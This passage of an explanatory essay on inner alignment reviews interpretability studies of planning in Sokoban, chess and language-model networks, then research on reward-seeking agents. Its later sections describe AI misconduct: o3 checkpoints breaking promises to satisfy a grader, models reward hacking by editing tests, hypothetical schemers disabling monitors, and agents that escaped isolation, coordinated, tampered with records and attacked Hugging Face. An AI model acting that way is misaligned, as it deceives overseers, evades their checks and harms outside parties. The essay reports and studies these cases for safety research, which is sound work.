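The search simply makes mistakes in all these cases, but a more worrying possibility is that something could exploit its weaknesses. John Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* describes how this might happen without anyone intending it. A search that checks only nearby options can miss a much better one behind a small barrier. If a pattern happens to raise such barriers, and the search then moves in ways that strengthen the pattern, a feedback loop begins. Wentworth calls the resulting patterns demons.

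One of his examples is a company that searches for profitable actions but depends on managers to suggest and choose them. Managers tend to favour actions that make the managers look good. Some of those actions change how the company evaluates managers, which makes it even easier for them to look good without choosing profitable actions. Over time, the company's choices may have less and less to do with profit.

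Another example is a gene that biases reproduction in its own favour. Some such genes cause more male births, and Wentworth notes that this can continue until the species dies out. The gene can keep spreading if it sits on the Y chromosome, because only males carry it. This explanation came up in the discussion after a reader objected that natural selection should increasingly favour females as males became more common.

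Readers also asked how a demon differs from a local optimum, a point where every nearby option is worse. Wentworth answered that a local optimum only traps a search that reaches it, whereas demons arise when patterns compete to steer the search and those that steer it better persist. He admits that he doesn't know which conditions produce demons. *Tessellating Hills* looked for the effect in gradient descent on a fairly simple mathematical function, but the function's designer had built in the self-strengthening effect and acknowledged that the model was contrived. The experiment shows how this effect could work, but not how often, if ever, it occurs when developers train real networks.

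In a 2021 debate about how to define inner alignment formally, one researcher argued that this kind of exploitation is the only problem that properly belongs to inner alignment. Inner alignment usually means making a trained system's own objective match the specified one. He began by claiming that an objective means nothing apart from the data. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" in a training set has exactly the same effect as swapping them in the scoring rule, so it makes no sense to call the rule correct and the data wrong.

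He therefore argued that to state fully what they want, designers must specify the objective, the data and any prior assumptions together. If they get all of these right, the best possible result of training is good by definition. Training can then go wrong only by failing to find that result, and the danger is that something inside the system exploits the failure. On this view, the agent that hoards keys does so because its training data was badly chosen, even though its reward correctly counted chests.

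He applied the same reasoning to self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose a system predicts whether a bank will fail, and customers withdraw their money if it predicts failure. Either prediction would come true, so rewarding accuracy doesn't settle which one the system should make. A hidden agent inside the system could use that freedom for its own ends, but even if the designers removed it, they still wouldn't have specified what they wanted.

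The main reply was that a problem can belong to both categories. He answered that the designers have to work out what they want anyway, which leaves only the exploitation of imperfect search. His opponent replied that working out what they want includes choosing good prior assumptions, and that the fear that some assumptions favour harmful inner optimizers is exactly what other researchers mean by the inner alignment problem. Both sides therefore agreed that someone has to solve this problem, but disagreed about what to call it.

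A more substantial objection was that training often isn't a search for the highest score. Engineers sometimes stop training early because they expect a lower-scoring network to work better on new data. If the score is only a rough guide, there may be no well-defined best result to compare with, and so no clear way to distinguish a bad objective from a bad search. Another participant added that designers can't realistically specify what they want so precisely that only good systems score well, so they would still face the question of which high-scoring system training produces.

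The debate ended without agreement. His opponent accepted that it might help to separate what a system aims at from how it handles uncertainty, but neither had a formal way to do so. The original argument identifies a distinct kind of failure, but its definition of a correct specification excludes by assumption much of what makes departures hard to predict. If we treat the data as part of the objective, we can correctly conclude that the hoarding agent's designers should add levels with more keys, but this doesn't let us predict what the agent will do in levels they never thought to add.

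## Search found inside trained networks

Inspecting a network's internal calculations provides evidence beyond its choices. If an agent always takes the smaller of two rewards, those calculations might show whether it ever evaluated the larger one. Researchers have looked for this kind of evidence in networks that play chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and in both they found representations of future moves that affect the next move. Most of this research was designed to explain how a network succeeds, so each study needs to be checked separately to see whether it also explains departures from the objective.

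### Reading a network and changing it

Each layer of a network produces numbers called activations, which change from one input to the next while the weights stay the same. A researcher can train a second model, called a probe, to predict some quantity from the activations, such as where a box will go next. Most probes are linear: they multiply each activation by its own fixed number and add up the results. A linear probe can do very little calculation, so if it predicts well, the network has probably already calculated that quantity.

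Even if a probe can read information from a network's activations, the network may not use it. Suppose the activations of a network that steers a car carry the colour of the sky. A probe could read the colour, but changing it in the activations would make no difference to the steering. Information can also be readable only because it correlates with something else that the network does use.

To test whether a network uses the information that a probe finds in its activations, a researcher has to change the activations and watch the behaviour. The researcher can add a pattern that the probe has learned to recognise, such as the one for "the box goes left from here". Other methods are to set some activations to zero (ablation) or replace them with activations from a run on a different input (activation patching). Any large enough disturbance will change the behaviour somehow, so the change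 should be the one expected if the activations represent what the researcher thinks they do. Researchers therefore also compare their edits with random ones of similar size.

A circuit description explains how a network's weights produce its activations. The weights are the same for every input, so the description can predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried. By contrast, an intervention is evidence only about inputs like those in the experiment.

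Two studies of Sokoban networks also define what a network must do to count as planning or searching. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) separates planning from search. It defines a plan as just a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. By these definitions, a network whose heuristics sketch one plan and then gradually correct it has a plan but doesn't search.

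### A network that plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on this game without giving it a planning algorithm or a model of the rules. The network runs the same three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next.

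After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of unfamiliar levels of ordinary difficulty, compared with 84% for a rival network built to simulate future moves. Guez and colleagues judged planning by its effects, testing whether the network handled new layouts, learned from little data and did better with more time to compute. It did all three, but a large enough set of heuristics might have done so too.

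The extra time consists of "thinking steps", in which the network sees the same position again and its chosen moves have no effect. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy of the network and found that six thinking steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%. The network solved some levels only with these steps. Without them, it pushed the first box in those levels onto a target about four steps too early, which can block the way for the other boxes.

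Here a search model explains a departure from the objective. The network's failures look like those of the short-sighted agent in the corridor, and in some levels extra thinking steps fix them without any change to its weights or reward. So we don't need to assume that the network has the wrong goal to explain its failures in those levels.

The network also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each move reduces its reward by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it does this to gain time for computation. Without that explanation, an observer might put the circles down to noise or even a liking for walking. Most of the 13,702 circles recorded began within the first five moves of a level, and forcing the network to take six thinking steps removed about three-quarters of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with a wait of the same length,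 the network's next 30 or more steps matched the path it had taken after circling in at least 60% of levels. This suggests that the circles serve no purpose beyond giving the network time to compute.

### From predicting a plan to changing it

Both teams trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it and which way the agent itself would next move there. Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to predict which box and which target came next. The table shows how well each of their probes predicted and how often an edit based on that probe changed the agent's action as intended. F1, scored from 0 to 100, is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

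| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The edits give little support for the idea that the network uses its representation of the next box nearly as much as its plan for the boxes, which is what we would have concluded from prediction alone. Some box edits failed when they called for pushes that would obviously get a box stuck, which the agent tended to resist. When Taufeeque and colleagues counted an edit as successful if it could produce any of the three other directions, the success rate rose to 82.5%.

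Bush and colleagues tried to change the agent's whole route. They built levels with a short route and a long route to the same goal, 200 for walking and 200 for pushing a box. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction to the first square of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

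| Layer edited | Long walk | Long walk, random edit | Long push | Long push, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits for walking varied widely in their success and worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance near the short route can drive the agent off it. The most convincing result is the long push in the third layer, because random edits almost never produced it.

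The plans also change in ways that suggest the network evaluates them. In some levels, the probe shows the network extending an appealing route, then abandoning it for a longer one that works. In others, the network reassigns a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues also checked 50 versions of the network saved early in training and found that the better a version represented its plan, the more it gained from thinking steps.

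Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in their sense. They couldn't find it holding several plans at once, or a number representing each plan's value. The benefit of thinking steps also didn't track the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, must examine.

### How the network extends a plan and drops it

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains how the same network builds its plans. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. The numbers in 59 of these channels, which the study calls path channels, describe future movement. A high number on a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing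 the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%.

The probes were imperfect guides because they gave some weight to channels that only correlated with the plan. Editing the agent's path channels directly changed its action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe by the same generous count. The 53.2% figure may be too low, because the agent's path channels matter only when it isn't pushing a box. A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the researcher may have edited the wrong thing.

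The network builds its plan with kernels, small grids of weights that calculate each square's new value from the old values around it. Some kernels place the first steps of a path next to the boxes and the targets. Others extend the path by one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two ends meet. Separate kernels handle going straight and turning, and the straight ones are stronger. Walls contribute negative numbers. When two directions are both active at one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

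An example with invented numbers shows how this process drops a bad plan. Suppose a path grows backwards from a target and reaches a junction with a strength of 1. The straight kernel multiplies by 0.9 and the turning kernel by 0.5, so the straight direction gets 0.9, the turn gets 0.5, and the path continues straight. Two squares farther on, the path hits a wall, which contributes −2. The same kernels that extend paths carry this number back, and after two squares it is −2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = −1.62. The straight direction now has 0.9 − 1.62 = −0.72, which is less than the turn's 0.5, so the path grows around the corner instead. The real network spreads these calculations over many channels but follows the same principle.

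In the study's example level, the path from the target goes straight at a junction, turns a corner and runs into a wall. The negative numbers spread back to the junction, and the path takes the other branch and meets the path coming from the box. To test this account, the researchers forced the numbers at that wall to be positive. The network then kept the bad path and planned to push the box through the wall. The researchers repeated the edit on 512 levels, wherever a plan faded next to a negative square. The edit stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 48.9% in the channels for imminent moves, where negative numbers also have other uses.

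Four more networks trained from different random starting weights developed the same machinery, so planning of this kind isn't a fluke of one training run, at least for this architecture on this game. In the original network, the mutual suppression between directions was in place after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

### An objective that nobody can point to

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* claims on this basis that inner optimizers exist. The network certainly represents options, predicts some consequences of actions, and selects, but its criterion for selecting is less clear. It does not appear to add up the value of a whole plan, and options compete one square at a time. But the numbers in the path channels behave partly like estimates of value, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them.

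They leave out how much each move adds to a path's length, though. The network usually finds the shortest path only because its kernels extend every path at about the same speed, so the shortest is normally the first to connect. To test whether the network favors the shortest path or the first to connect, the researchers wrote two unfinished paths into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The network chose the longer one, which reached the target with higher activation. When the long path was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one.

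The longer route takes six extra pushes at 0.1 points each, so it wastes at least 0.6 points. The network's criterion is roughly "whichever path connects first and most strongly". This is a proxy for the specified objective, and it led to a small departure as soon as the two favoured different routes. The researchers found this by reasoning from the mechanism, which makes it better evidence than an explanation devised afterwards, but they had to write to the network's memory to cause the departure. A more natural test would offer a long path with one bend and a slightly shorter path with many. Straight kernels are stronger than turning ones, so the network might take the longer path, whereas a search for the fewest steps would take the shorter one.

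The network fails more seriously on larger levels. It was trained on 10 × 10 grids, counting the outer walls. With a small adapter for reading out its moves, it can also play on larger grids. It solves simple zigzag corridors in grids up to 15 × 15 but fails from 16 × 16 upwards, however many thinking steps it gets. A model that described the network's budget as time to think would wrongly predict that more time helps.

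The kernels show that, contrary to that model, each extension weakens the path a little, so a long path fades before it connects. If each square kept a hypothetical 90% of the strength, about 21% would remain after 15 squares and 4% after 30. Extra time doesn't restore the strength, but multiplying the weights that maintain the network's memory by 1.2 does, and this let the network solve zigzags up to 25 × 25. With a factor of 1.4 on a 40 × 40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and the other activations became chaotic. An observer who saw only the agent's moves could have learned that extra thinking steps don't help, but would have had no reason to try increasing these weights.

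The account doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Sometimes moving the agent by a single square changes the plan, and nobody has traced why.

### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that proposes moves, with the tree search switched off. The network is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It runs through its layers once per move and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Without the tree search, it still has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

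Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version doesn't. In each, Leela moves, the opponent replies, and Leela then plays the third move, which follows up the first. If Leela looks ahead, the third move should affect its choice of the first.

To test this, they changed a detail of each position, such as a single piece, in a way that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker version's. Then they ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations on one square with those from the altered position. In the tenth layer, doing this to the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in its probability from 50% to 13%. The average reduction for the most sensitive of the ordinary squares was 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about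 37%.

A second intervention was far more precise. A transformer's attention has many separate heads, which here pass information between squares. In one twelfth-layer head, a single number controls how much information flows from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a smaller effect. A probe could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy.

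This is strong evidence that Leela's network uses a future move to choose the present one, at least in these puzzles. It is weaker evidence of search, because the experiments follow only the correct line and don't show Leela comparing it with others. The results also depend on which puzzles were selected. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as Leela's first move, usually because Leela has sacrificed a piece there, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Leela solves every one of these puzzles, so the study helps explain its successes but not any departures from its objective.

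### Checkmates that the network finds and then drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that Leela's network gets wrong. They used the logit lens, which removes the contribution of all layers after a chosen one and shows which move the network would then make. In many positions, a middle layer favored the winning move but the final output was a different one. With nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", against 23,601 that the network solved. The winning line ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, and about half of those checkmates take only two of the player's own moves.

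A failure of look-ahead probably doesn't explain the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles and found the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move was represented in the activations, and disturbing that representation made the correct first move even less likely. The researchers had also kept only puzzles where the network gave each correct follow-up move a probability above 50% once the first move had been played for it.

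In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Later layers increasingly favour safety over attack. When the researchers shifted the activations to counter this preference, the network found the winning move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

This is a real departure from the specified objective. Training taught the network to imitate how the full engine's tree search divided its visits among moves, and in these positions almost all the visits would have gone to the solution. The best explanation seems to be that a heuristic that is sensible in most positions overrides a correct look-ahead. Anyone who modelled the network as a search for the strongest line would wrongly predict that it plays the checkmate.

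A single criterion can't describe both the network's moves and its second output, which estimates its chance of winning. Adding a dislike of sacrifices to the search model's criterion would fit the moves better, but in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles the second output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the chosen move. Two parts of one network also conflicted in the CoinRun agent whose critic gave the wall a higher value.

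These results call for caution, partly because the middle layers play poor chess. The network is rated 1,670 when cut off one layer before the end, compared with 2,268 when whole. A layer that favours checks and captures will find some sacrifices by luck, so the repeated look-ahead experiments matter more than the logit lens. Steering recovered most but not all of the forgotten moves, so safety is unlikely to explain every case. A network that played more boldly in every position might also lose games that it now wins by playing quietly.

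### Planning a rhyme

Language models provide a smaller example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" as a possible last word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led up to "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote one that ended in "green".

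So the model plans a rhyming word in advance rather than looking for one when it reaches the end of the line. The planned word is a sort of goal, and researchers can replace it, but it lasts for only one line, so it doesn't show what the model aims at over a whole conversation. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* also points out that this kind of explanation holds only for the prompt studied, whereas an analysis of weights covers every input. And the model was doing well at the task, so there was no departure from its objective to explain.

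### Retargeting the search

If a network contains a search, engineers might be able to give it a better objective. A proposal known as "retargeting the search" assumes that training produces general-purpose search, and that the system has an internal concept close to what its designers want, such as the user's intention. Engineers would find both and write the concept into the part of the network that holds the search's goal. The system would then have the right objective because engineers had put it there. Someone would still have to choose that objective, and the proposal's supporters concede that they wouldn't trust the method on a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong objective could be disastrous.

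The closest thing to a test comes from the maze network that learned to find cheese in the top-right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) identified eleven channels that track the cheese's location. Editing them could steer the network to a place with no cheese, but only some of the time. The network was also drawn to the corner itself, and the edits didn't change that. Having two goals helps explain how the network departs from its objective, since it will pass by the cheese when the pull of the corner is stronger. The result supports half of the proposal, that a goal's location can be a replaceable input. But the paper didn't identify a search that used this representation of the goal.

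In Sokoban, by contrast, the procedure is well understood, but the edits mostly changed the route to the same goal. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped enforcing a bad plan, the network usually made a better one and followed it. Writing a false target into the channels that mark the targets would come closer to retargeting, and might well work for any square on the board, since training put the targets in many places. Getting the network to keep boxes away from targets would be harder, because its kernels start and stop paths at targets regardless of the intended goal.

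Critics of the proposal expect this to be the usual situation, because training fits a search's heuristics to one goal, and changing the goal would leave the search looking in the wrong places. One critic gives the example of Stockfish, a strong chess program. If someone asked it to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, its rules for spotting winning moves would be of little use and its tables of solved endgames would be worthless.

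Defenders reply that a system can produce heuristics for new goals as it needs them, by dropping constraints such as the walls of a maze. They also point out that people find ways to do fairly arbitrary tasks at work. Critics answer that people are much better at some goals than at others, and that a retargeted system might lose badly to systems whose heuristics suit their goals. How much that matters depends on how strong the competition is. The Sokoban network suggests that both sides are partly right, because the kernels that extend a path would be useful for many goals, while those that start and stop it are useful for only one.

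There may also be no single goal to replace, since the same search can serve many subgoals, perhaps including the language model's rhymes. Defenders would change only the outermost goal, which all the subgoals serve. A critic objected that some other part of the system must determine what to search for, and it's unclear what would happen to that part. The maze network, which is drawn to two things, doesn't seem to have an outermost goal.

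A new target would not have helped Leela with the forgotten puzzles either. Its look-ahead had already found the checkmate, and the error came from how the later layers used that result. A developer who found the look-ahead and checked only that it aimed at winning would have missed the cause of the failure.

A more modest use of the same tools would be to check during training what a network's search is coming to aim at. If developers could do this, they could change the training and try again instead of editing the finished network, which would avoid some of these difficulties. They would still need to recognise the objective. Doing so in the Sokoban network, which has only about 1.3 million weights, took an analysis of individual kernels and an experiment with two half-finished paths.

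## Language-model agents and what they aim at

The Sokoban network was small enough for researchers to trace its plans from square to square. Nobody can do that for a large language model, let alone for an agent, which is a model that carries out a long task by running programs, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Researchers instead infer what an agent aims at by reasoning about what its training would have favoured, changing its beliefs to see whether its behaviour changes, and reading what it writes while it works.

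### Motivations that get themselves selected

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model for predicting a system's motivations from how training selects behaviour. It treats the system as a collection of cognitive patterns, pieces of internal processing that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. For example, a tendency to agree with users will grow if agreeable answers score well.

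The model uses a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from an agent's actions to their consequences. For a coding agent, one path might start with a code change that makes the tests pass. The grader then gives a high reward, training strengthens the pattern that led to the change, and the pattern influences the agent after its release. That influence may give the agent power over later events. A motivation can aim at any point along this path, and training favours it if pursuing that aim also gets the pattern strengthened.

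Three classes of motivation do this well:

- Fitness-seekers want influence after release for its own sake, or want something just before it on the path, such as reward.
- Schemers want power in the long run for some other purpose, and they seek influence after release as a means to it.
- Kludges want a mixture of things that tended to bring reward in training, such as passing particular tests or pleasing the user.

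If there is one best way to behave in training, ideal versions of the fitness-seeker, the schemer and the kludge will all behave that way, even if it involves cheating on a test. Like the two agents in the corridor of keys and chests, they behave differently only later. A capable fitness-seeker should find new ways to raise its score when they become available. A schemer might wait until after its release and then disable the systems that monitor it. A kludge is less likely to carry out a plan unlike anything it did in training.

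Since equal rewards can't separate the classes, the forecast depends on the priors, which are how likely each motivation was before selection. Nobody has measured these, so the following example uses invented priors of 90% for a kludge, 9% for a fitness-seeker and 1% for a schemer. If the kludge's habits fail on hard tasks and lower its reward by 0.2, the reweighting formula for training with a drift penalty, with β = 0.05, divides its odds relative to the other two by about 55. The chances become 14%, 77% and 9%. The fitness-seeker is still nine times as likely as the schemer, because training rewarded them equally.

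The model is meant to forecast how AI systems behave after release, but it has large gaps. One of its proponents has since said that it omits what may be the main cause of AI motivations, a system's own reflection on what it wants. It also leaves out the specific ways a motivation can arise in training and how motivations might change after release. Human motives owe a great deal to culture as well as natural selection, and AI motivations may likewise change after training, especially if AI systems get better memories, keep learning and communicate with one another.

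### Planting opposite beliefs about the grader

One of these motivations can now be studied experimentally. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines "reward-seeking" as a model's tendency to keep track of its grader and act on its beliefs about what will earn that grader's approval. The grader may be the process that scores the model in training, a test, or a monitor that watches it after release. The definition covers both a schemer that pleases the grader for ulterior reasons and a fitness-seeker that wants the reward itself, but not a model that earns high reward through useful habits without representing the grader. The same model may seek reward on coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

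The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted to change only what a model believed about its grader. Stating this in the prompt doesn't work well, because the model may not believe it, or may recognise a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. In one trial, a model said it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that.

They instead used synthetic document fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers that treat some claim as true. The documents described what an authority preferred but never showed an AI system acting on that preference, so the model had no examples of the behaviour to copy.

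Changing a model's belief about what one authority prefers was not enough, because the model could assume that other authorities agreed. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law favoured a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership agreed with European law and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might adopt a style the grader likes because it assumes users like it too.

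They therefore set two authorities against each other and trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the Python programming language, and users prefer explicit loops. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the gap is

Δ = logit R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − logit R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions),

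where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)). If the copies use comprehensions in 80% and 30% of answers, the gap is 1.39 + 0.85, or about 2.2. A model that sides with users gets a negative gap, and one that always uses comprehensions gets zero. The logit keeps the measure useful when a rate is already close to 0 or 100%.

Like the test needed for the flattering assistant, this experiment changes a belief and keeps everything else as constant as possible. It can show which authority's wishes are part of the criterion a model acts on, but not that the model compares options, because a learned rule such as "do whatever graders like" would produce the same gap.

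### The grader's growing pull on o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which they included as an authority that should matter little to a coding model. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three features of coding style and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour rose during training in every pair that included the grader. In the other pairs, the gap between the two authorities changed comparatively little. We would expect larger changes in those pairs too if later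 checkpoints had merely become more responsive to documents about any authority. The rise was clear on short programming problems, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests.

Coding style has few consequences, so the researchers also planted beliefs about honesty. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these roles. The test required the agent to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool, even though it needed that tool to finish its work.

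| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as after it saw ones stating that the grader rewarded completion, so those documents didn't make it dishonest. Documents stating the opposite about the grader made it keep its word, even though they also stated that the leadership wanted the task finished. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty. In a second test, the agent faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The gap between the effects of the two sets was again small in the early checkpoint and large in the late one.

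A fixed aim of finishing the task can't explain the drop to 9%, and an aim of pleasing the leadership would have produced the opposite result. Of the explanations the experiment compares, only an aim of satisfying the grader accounts for both late figures. That explanation also suggests that this checkpoint would probably break promises again if it came to believe that its grader no longer checked for honesty.

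### Checking the measurement

Before testing o3, the researchers tried the method on models whose aims they had chosen. They took gpt-oss-120b, a language model OpenAI released for others to modify, and trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three versions. But on the other three tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

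Højmark and colleagues attribute the result to that version of the model. They note that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and that the wish to please users was the one training had instilled least firmly. Their explanation is plausible, since the training did move the gap towards users. But it means a positive gap alone can't establish whom a model was trained to please. Changes between versions of one model are better evidence, because any bias in the documents should affect both versions.

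Two models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, were used as a further check. Redwood had rewarded them for code that passed its tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. This is reward hacking, or raising the score without doing the task as intended. The mean shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had separately formed the impression that its gpt-oss model had absorbed the training more deeply than its Kimi model.

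These averages come from comparing comprehensions with loops on short Python problems. The grader's advantage also grew on most of the other tests, and the main exception was Kimi's results on the promise test. Since the planted documents never mentioned editing tests, a narrow habit of editing tests wouldn't explain why the models also changed their coding style to suit the grader.

The study has other weaknesses. Each result comes from one fine-tuned copy, and when the researchers repeated an earlier version of the procedure five times, the rates varied by 4 to 6 points. That probably understates the noise, because any two of the five sets of documents shared more than 80% of their contents. The gaps in the promise test are far larger than this variation. More seriously, the fine-tuning may have changed the models in other ways that the researchers missed, because they didn't compare the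 copies with the originals on a wide range of unrelated prompts.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. In complicated settings the copies often failed to recall the planted beliefs, so a gap of zero might only mean that the documents hadn't instilled them. The researchers also had to adjust the method many times before it gave reliable results, and they worry that a more capable model might notice that someone had planted its beliefs.

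### What written reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this chain of thought can be a partial record of a search. In one transcript, the late o3 checkpoint considered admitting to the supervisor that it couldn't finish the task. It recalled that the leadership would count a broken commitment as a failure, but predicted that the grader would run the tests and fail an unfinished program. It then decided to make the commitment and break it.

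The gap between two copies shows that beliefs about the grader matter. This transcript also shows an option the model rejected and the consequence it expected. An observer who saw only the model's behaviour couldn't tell whether it had ever considered being honest. However, the researchers chose this transcript because it was unusually clear, and the record is often incomplete.

In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such actions without writing about the grader. A model can also discuss its grader at length and then ignore what the grader rewards.

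Evidence from inside other models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that read the model's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, pushing the activations away from a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. As with the Sokoban probes, changing the activations gives stronger evidence than reading them.

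A chain of thought is therefore useful for choosing which options and beliefs to test. It can't establish what the model would have done with different beliefs, and if it doesn't mention the grader, that is weak evidence that the grader didn't affect what the model did.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each supposedly in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages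 and files.

Each agent had to attack a practice program through one specified weakness and return a piece of data as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of these programs can't be broken into that way, and most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given one of these impossible tasks. Within hours of first exchanging messages, the agents had a shortcut that produced the required data for any task. Yet they continued for days, tampering with records and eventually breaking into another company's systems.

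Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main motive in the Hugging Face incident was to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents believed that it would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so an agent that submitted the shortcut answer would have passed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives OpenAI's early explanation, that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. This explanation fits poorly with the evidence, because many agents were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and the shortcut had already given them the data that a solution would have produced.

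A search model explains this. The criterion was a pass from the scorer, the options included actions that the agents recognised as out of bounds, and the budget was large because hundreds of agents pooled their work. The false belief about the scorer made the easy option look worthless. The model therefore predicts that a true statement about the scorer could have prevented many of the violations. A list of the violations alone might lead someone to predict more of them wherever tasks are impossible, but would give no reason to expect that correcting the belief would help. Nobody has tested the model's prediction, and the evidence suggests that each agent aimed at more than a pass for itself.

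Some agents ran experiments that risked their own tasks to gather information for the others. Many of them had little to lose, either because they were running out of time or because they thought the scorer would fail them anyway, but that doesn't explain why they helped. They may have wanted the whole group to pass. They may also have been doing what other agents asked, since an OpenAI researcher said that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent.

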